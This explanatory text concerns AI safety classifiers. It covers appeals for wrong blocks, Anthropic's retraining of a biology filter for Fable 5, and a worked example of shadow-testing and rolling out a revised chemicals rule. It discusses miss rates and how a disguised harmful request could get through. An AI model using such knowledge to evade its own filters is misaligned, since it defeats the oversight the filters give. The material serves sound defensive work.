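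Users can report wrong blocks to Anthropic through its feedback buttons or, for API requests, an appeal form. A feedback report may help the user eventually, but it doesn't unblock their current work. According to Anthropic, Opus 5.5 isn't available in the Cyber Verification Program, so an approved security team that wants fewer restrictions has to use an older model such as Opus 5.

An operator that depends on one of these programmes should prepare for losing access. It can test an older or rival model on the same tasks, and keep the approval email and the settings that worked. For its own rules, the operator can do better than OpenAI's verification appeals by sending each appeal to someone who can see the reason for the decision and change the outcome.

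### The revision of Fable 5's biology classifier

When many legitimate users need the same exception, the owner should change the rule. Anthropic did this for Fable 5, which it had launched with almost all biology questions blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company chose this broad block because the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon, and the classifier couldn't yet separate dangerous requests from harmless ones precisely enough. Building a better classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

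The early classifier therefore had a wide safety margin and flagged requests that were very likely harmless. Somebody who asked Fable to explain a blood test, for example, could get an answer from a weaker model instead. Anthropic counts such cases as false positives, but the classifier was working roughly as its designers intended. Retraining it on the old rules would have changed little, so Anthropic revised the rules first.

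Anthropic rewrote the document that defines which content the classifier should block, and described the harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data produced from the revised rules. In testing, the new version reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% across Anthropic's products. Fable now answers most everyday questions about health and biology, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

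The 85% reduction in fallbacks measures convenience. If the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, the new one would cause 150, and Fable would answer the other 850 requests. Switching the classifier off would have reduced fallbacks by 100%. To judge the change, an outsider would also need to know how many of those 850 requests are dangerous. If 1% are, Fable now answers eight or nine dangerous requests, and if one in 10,000 is, it probably answers none.

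Anthropic gives no figure for missed cases before or after the change. It says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research, but "generally" could describe a classifier that misses one request in 1,000 or one in 20. Anthropic could probably have published an overall miss rate at little risk, since it wouldn't reveal which wording gets through, though there may be reasons to withhold more detail.

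### Replacing a rule

The firm can measure both kinds of error when it corrects its own filter. Suppose customers keep complaining that the dangerous-chemicals rule blocks questions about storing cleaning products safely. The filter team collects 200 false blocks, some from complaints and some from its random samples, and includes the full text the filter read for each. It also assembles 100 requests that the policy prohibits. Then it writes version 13 of the rule, which allows questions about storage and disposal.

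The team first replays the saved requests in a test system. Version 13 allows 170 of the 200 harmless requests and blocks all 100 prohibited ones. These results are encouraging but weaker evidence than they seem. The team chose harmless requests that version 12 had blocked, so version 13 could not have done worse on them. The test can't show whether version 13 blocks harmless requests that version 12 allowed, because the collection contains none. Version 13 may also miss some prohibited requests, since a rule that misses 3% of them would still have about a 5% chance of blocking all 100.

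The team therefore tries version 13 on live traffic without letting it block anything. Some products have a setting for this. *Review Blocked Requests*, from the AI gateway maker Redpanda, advises operators to set a changed policy to "detect", so that it records what it finds without acting. But if the operator switches the existing rule to "detect", nothing enforces it during tuning. It is safer to keep version 12 blocking and run version 13 beside it.

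After a week and 70,000 requests, the team compares the two versions. It needs to read only the 102 requests on which they disagree:

| Result | Requests | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions block | 50 | Not reviewed | Not reviewed |
| Only version 12 blocks | 90 | 86 | 4 |
| Only version 13 blocks | 12 | 9 | 3 |

Version 13 would make 77 fewer false blocks a week (86 − 9) and miss one more harmful request (4 − 3). A difference of one could easily be chance, but the team should still read the four new misses because they may have something in common. If all four hide a request for a toxic mixture inside a question about storage, customers have already found a gap in version 13, and the team should close it before release.

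The comparison can't reveal harmful requests that both versions allow, so the team still needs its prohibited test requests. It also can't show how version 13 would treat replies to messages that version 12 blocked, because the assistant never wrote those replies.

Version 13 can then start blocking for 5% of conversations. The firm should divide traffic by conversation rather than by request, or the same customer could get an answer to one question and a block on the next. A 5% share is about 500 requests a day, and at the rate seen in the trial, version 13 would block only about one of them every two days. That is too few to confirm the error rates, even over a month, but this stage can catch gross faults. If a programming error makes version 13 block everything, the firm will see about 20 blocks in the first hour, and most customers will be unaffected. If nothing goes wrong, the firm can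 extend version 13 to half of its traffic and then to all of it.

Before the release, the team should decide which results would make it go back to version 12, and test that it can. Restoring the old rule may not be enough. If version 13 came with a change to how the assistant labels its messages, version 12 may be unable to read them. A rollback would also bring back the false blocks on storage questions, so the team should warn customer service to expect complaints. If the firm gave any business customers an exception because of those blocks, it should remove the exception only once it is sure that version 13 will stay.
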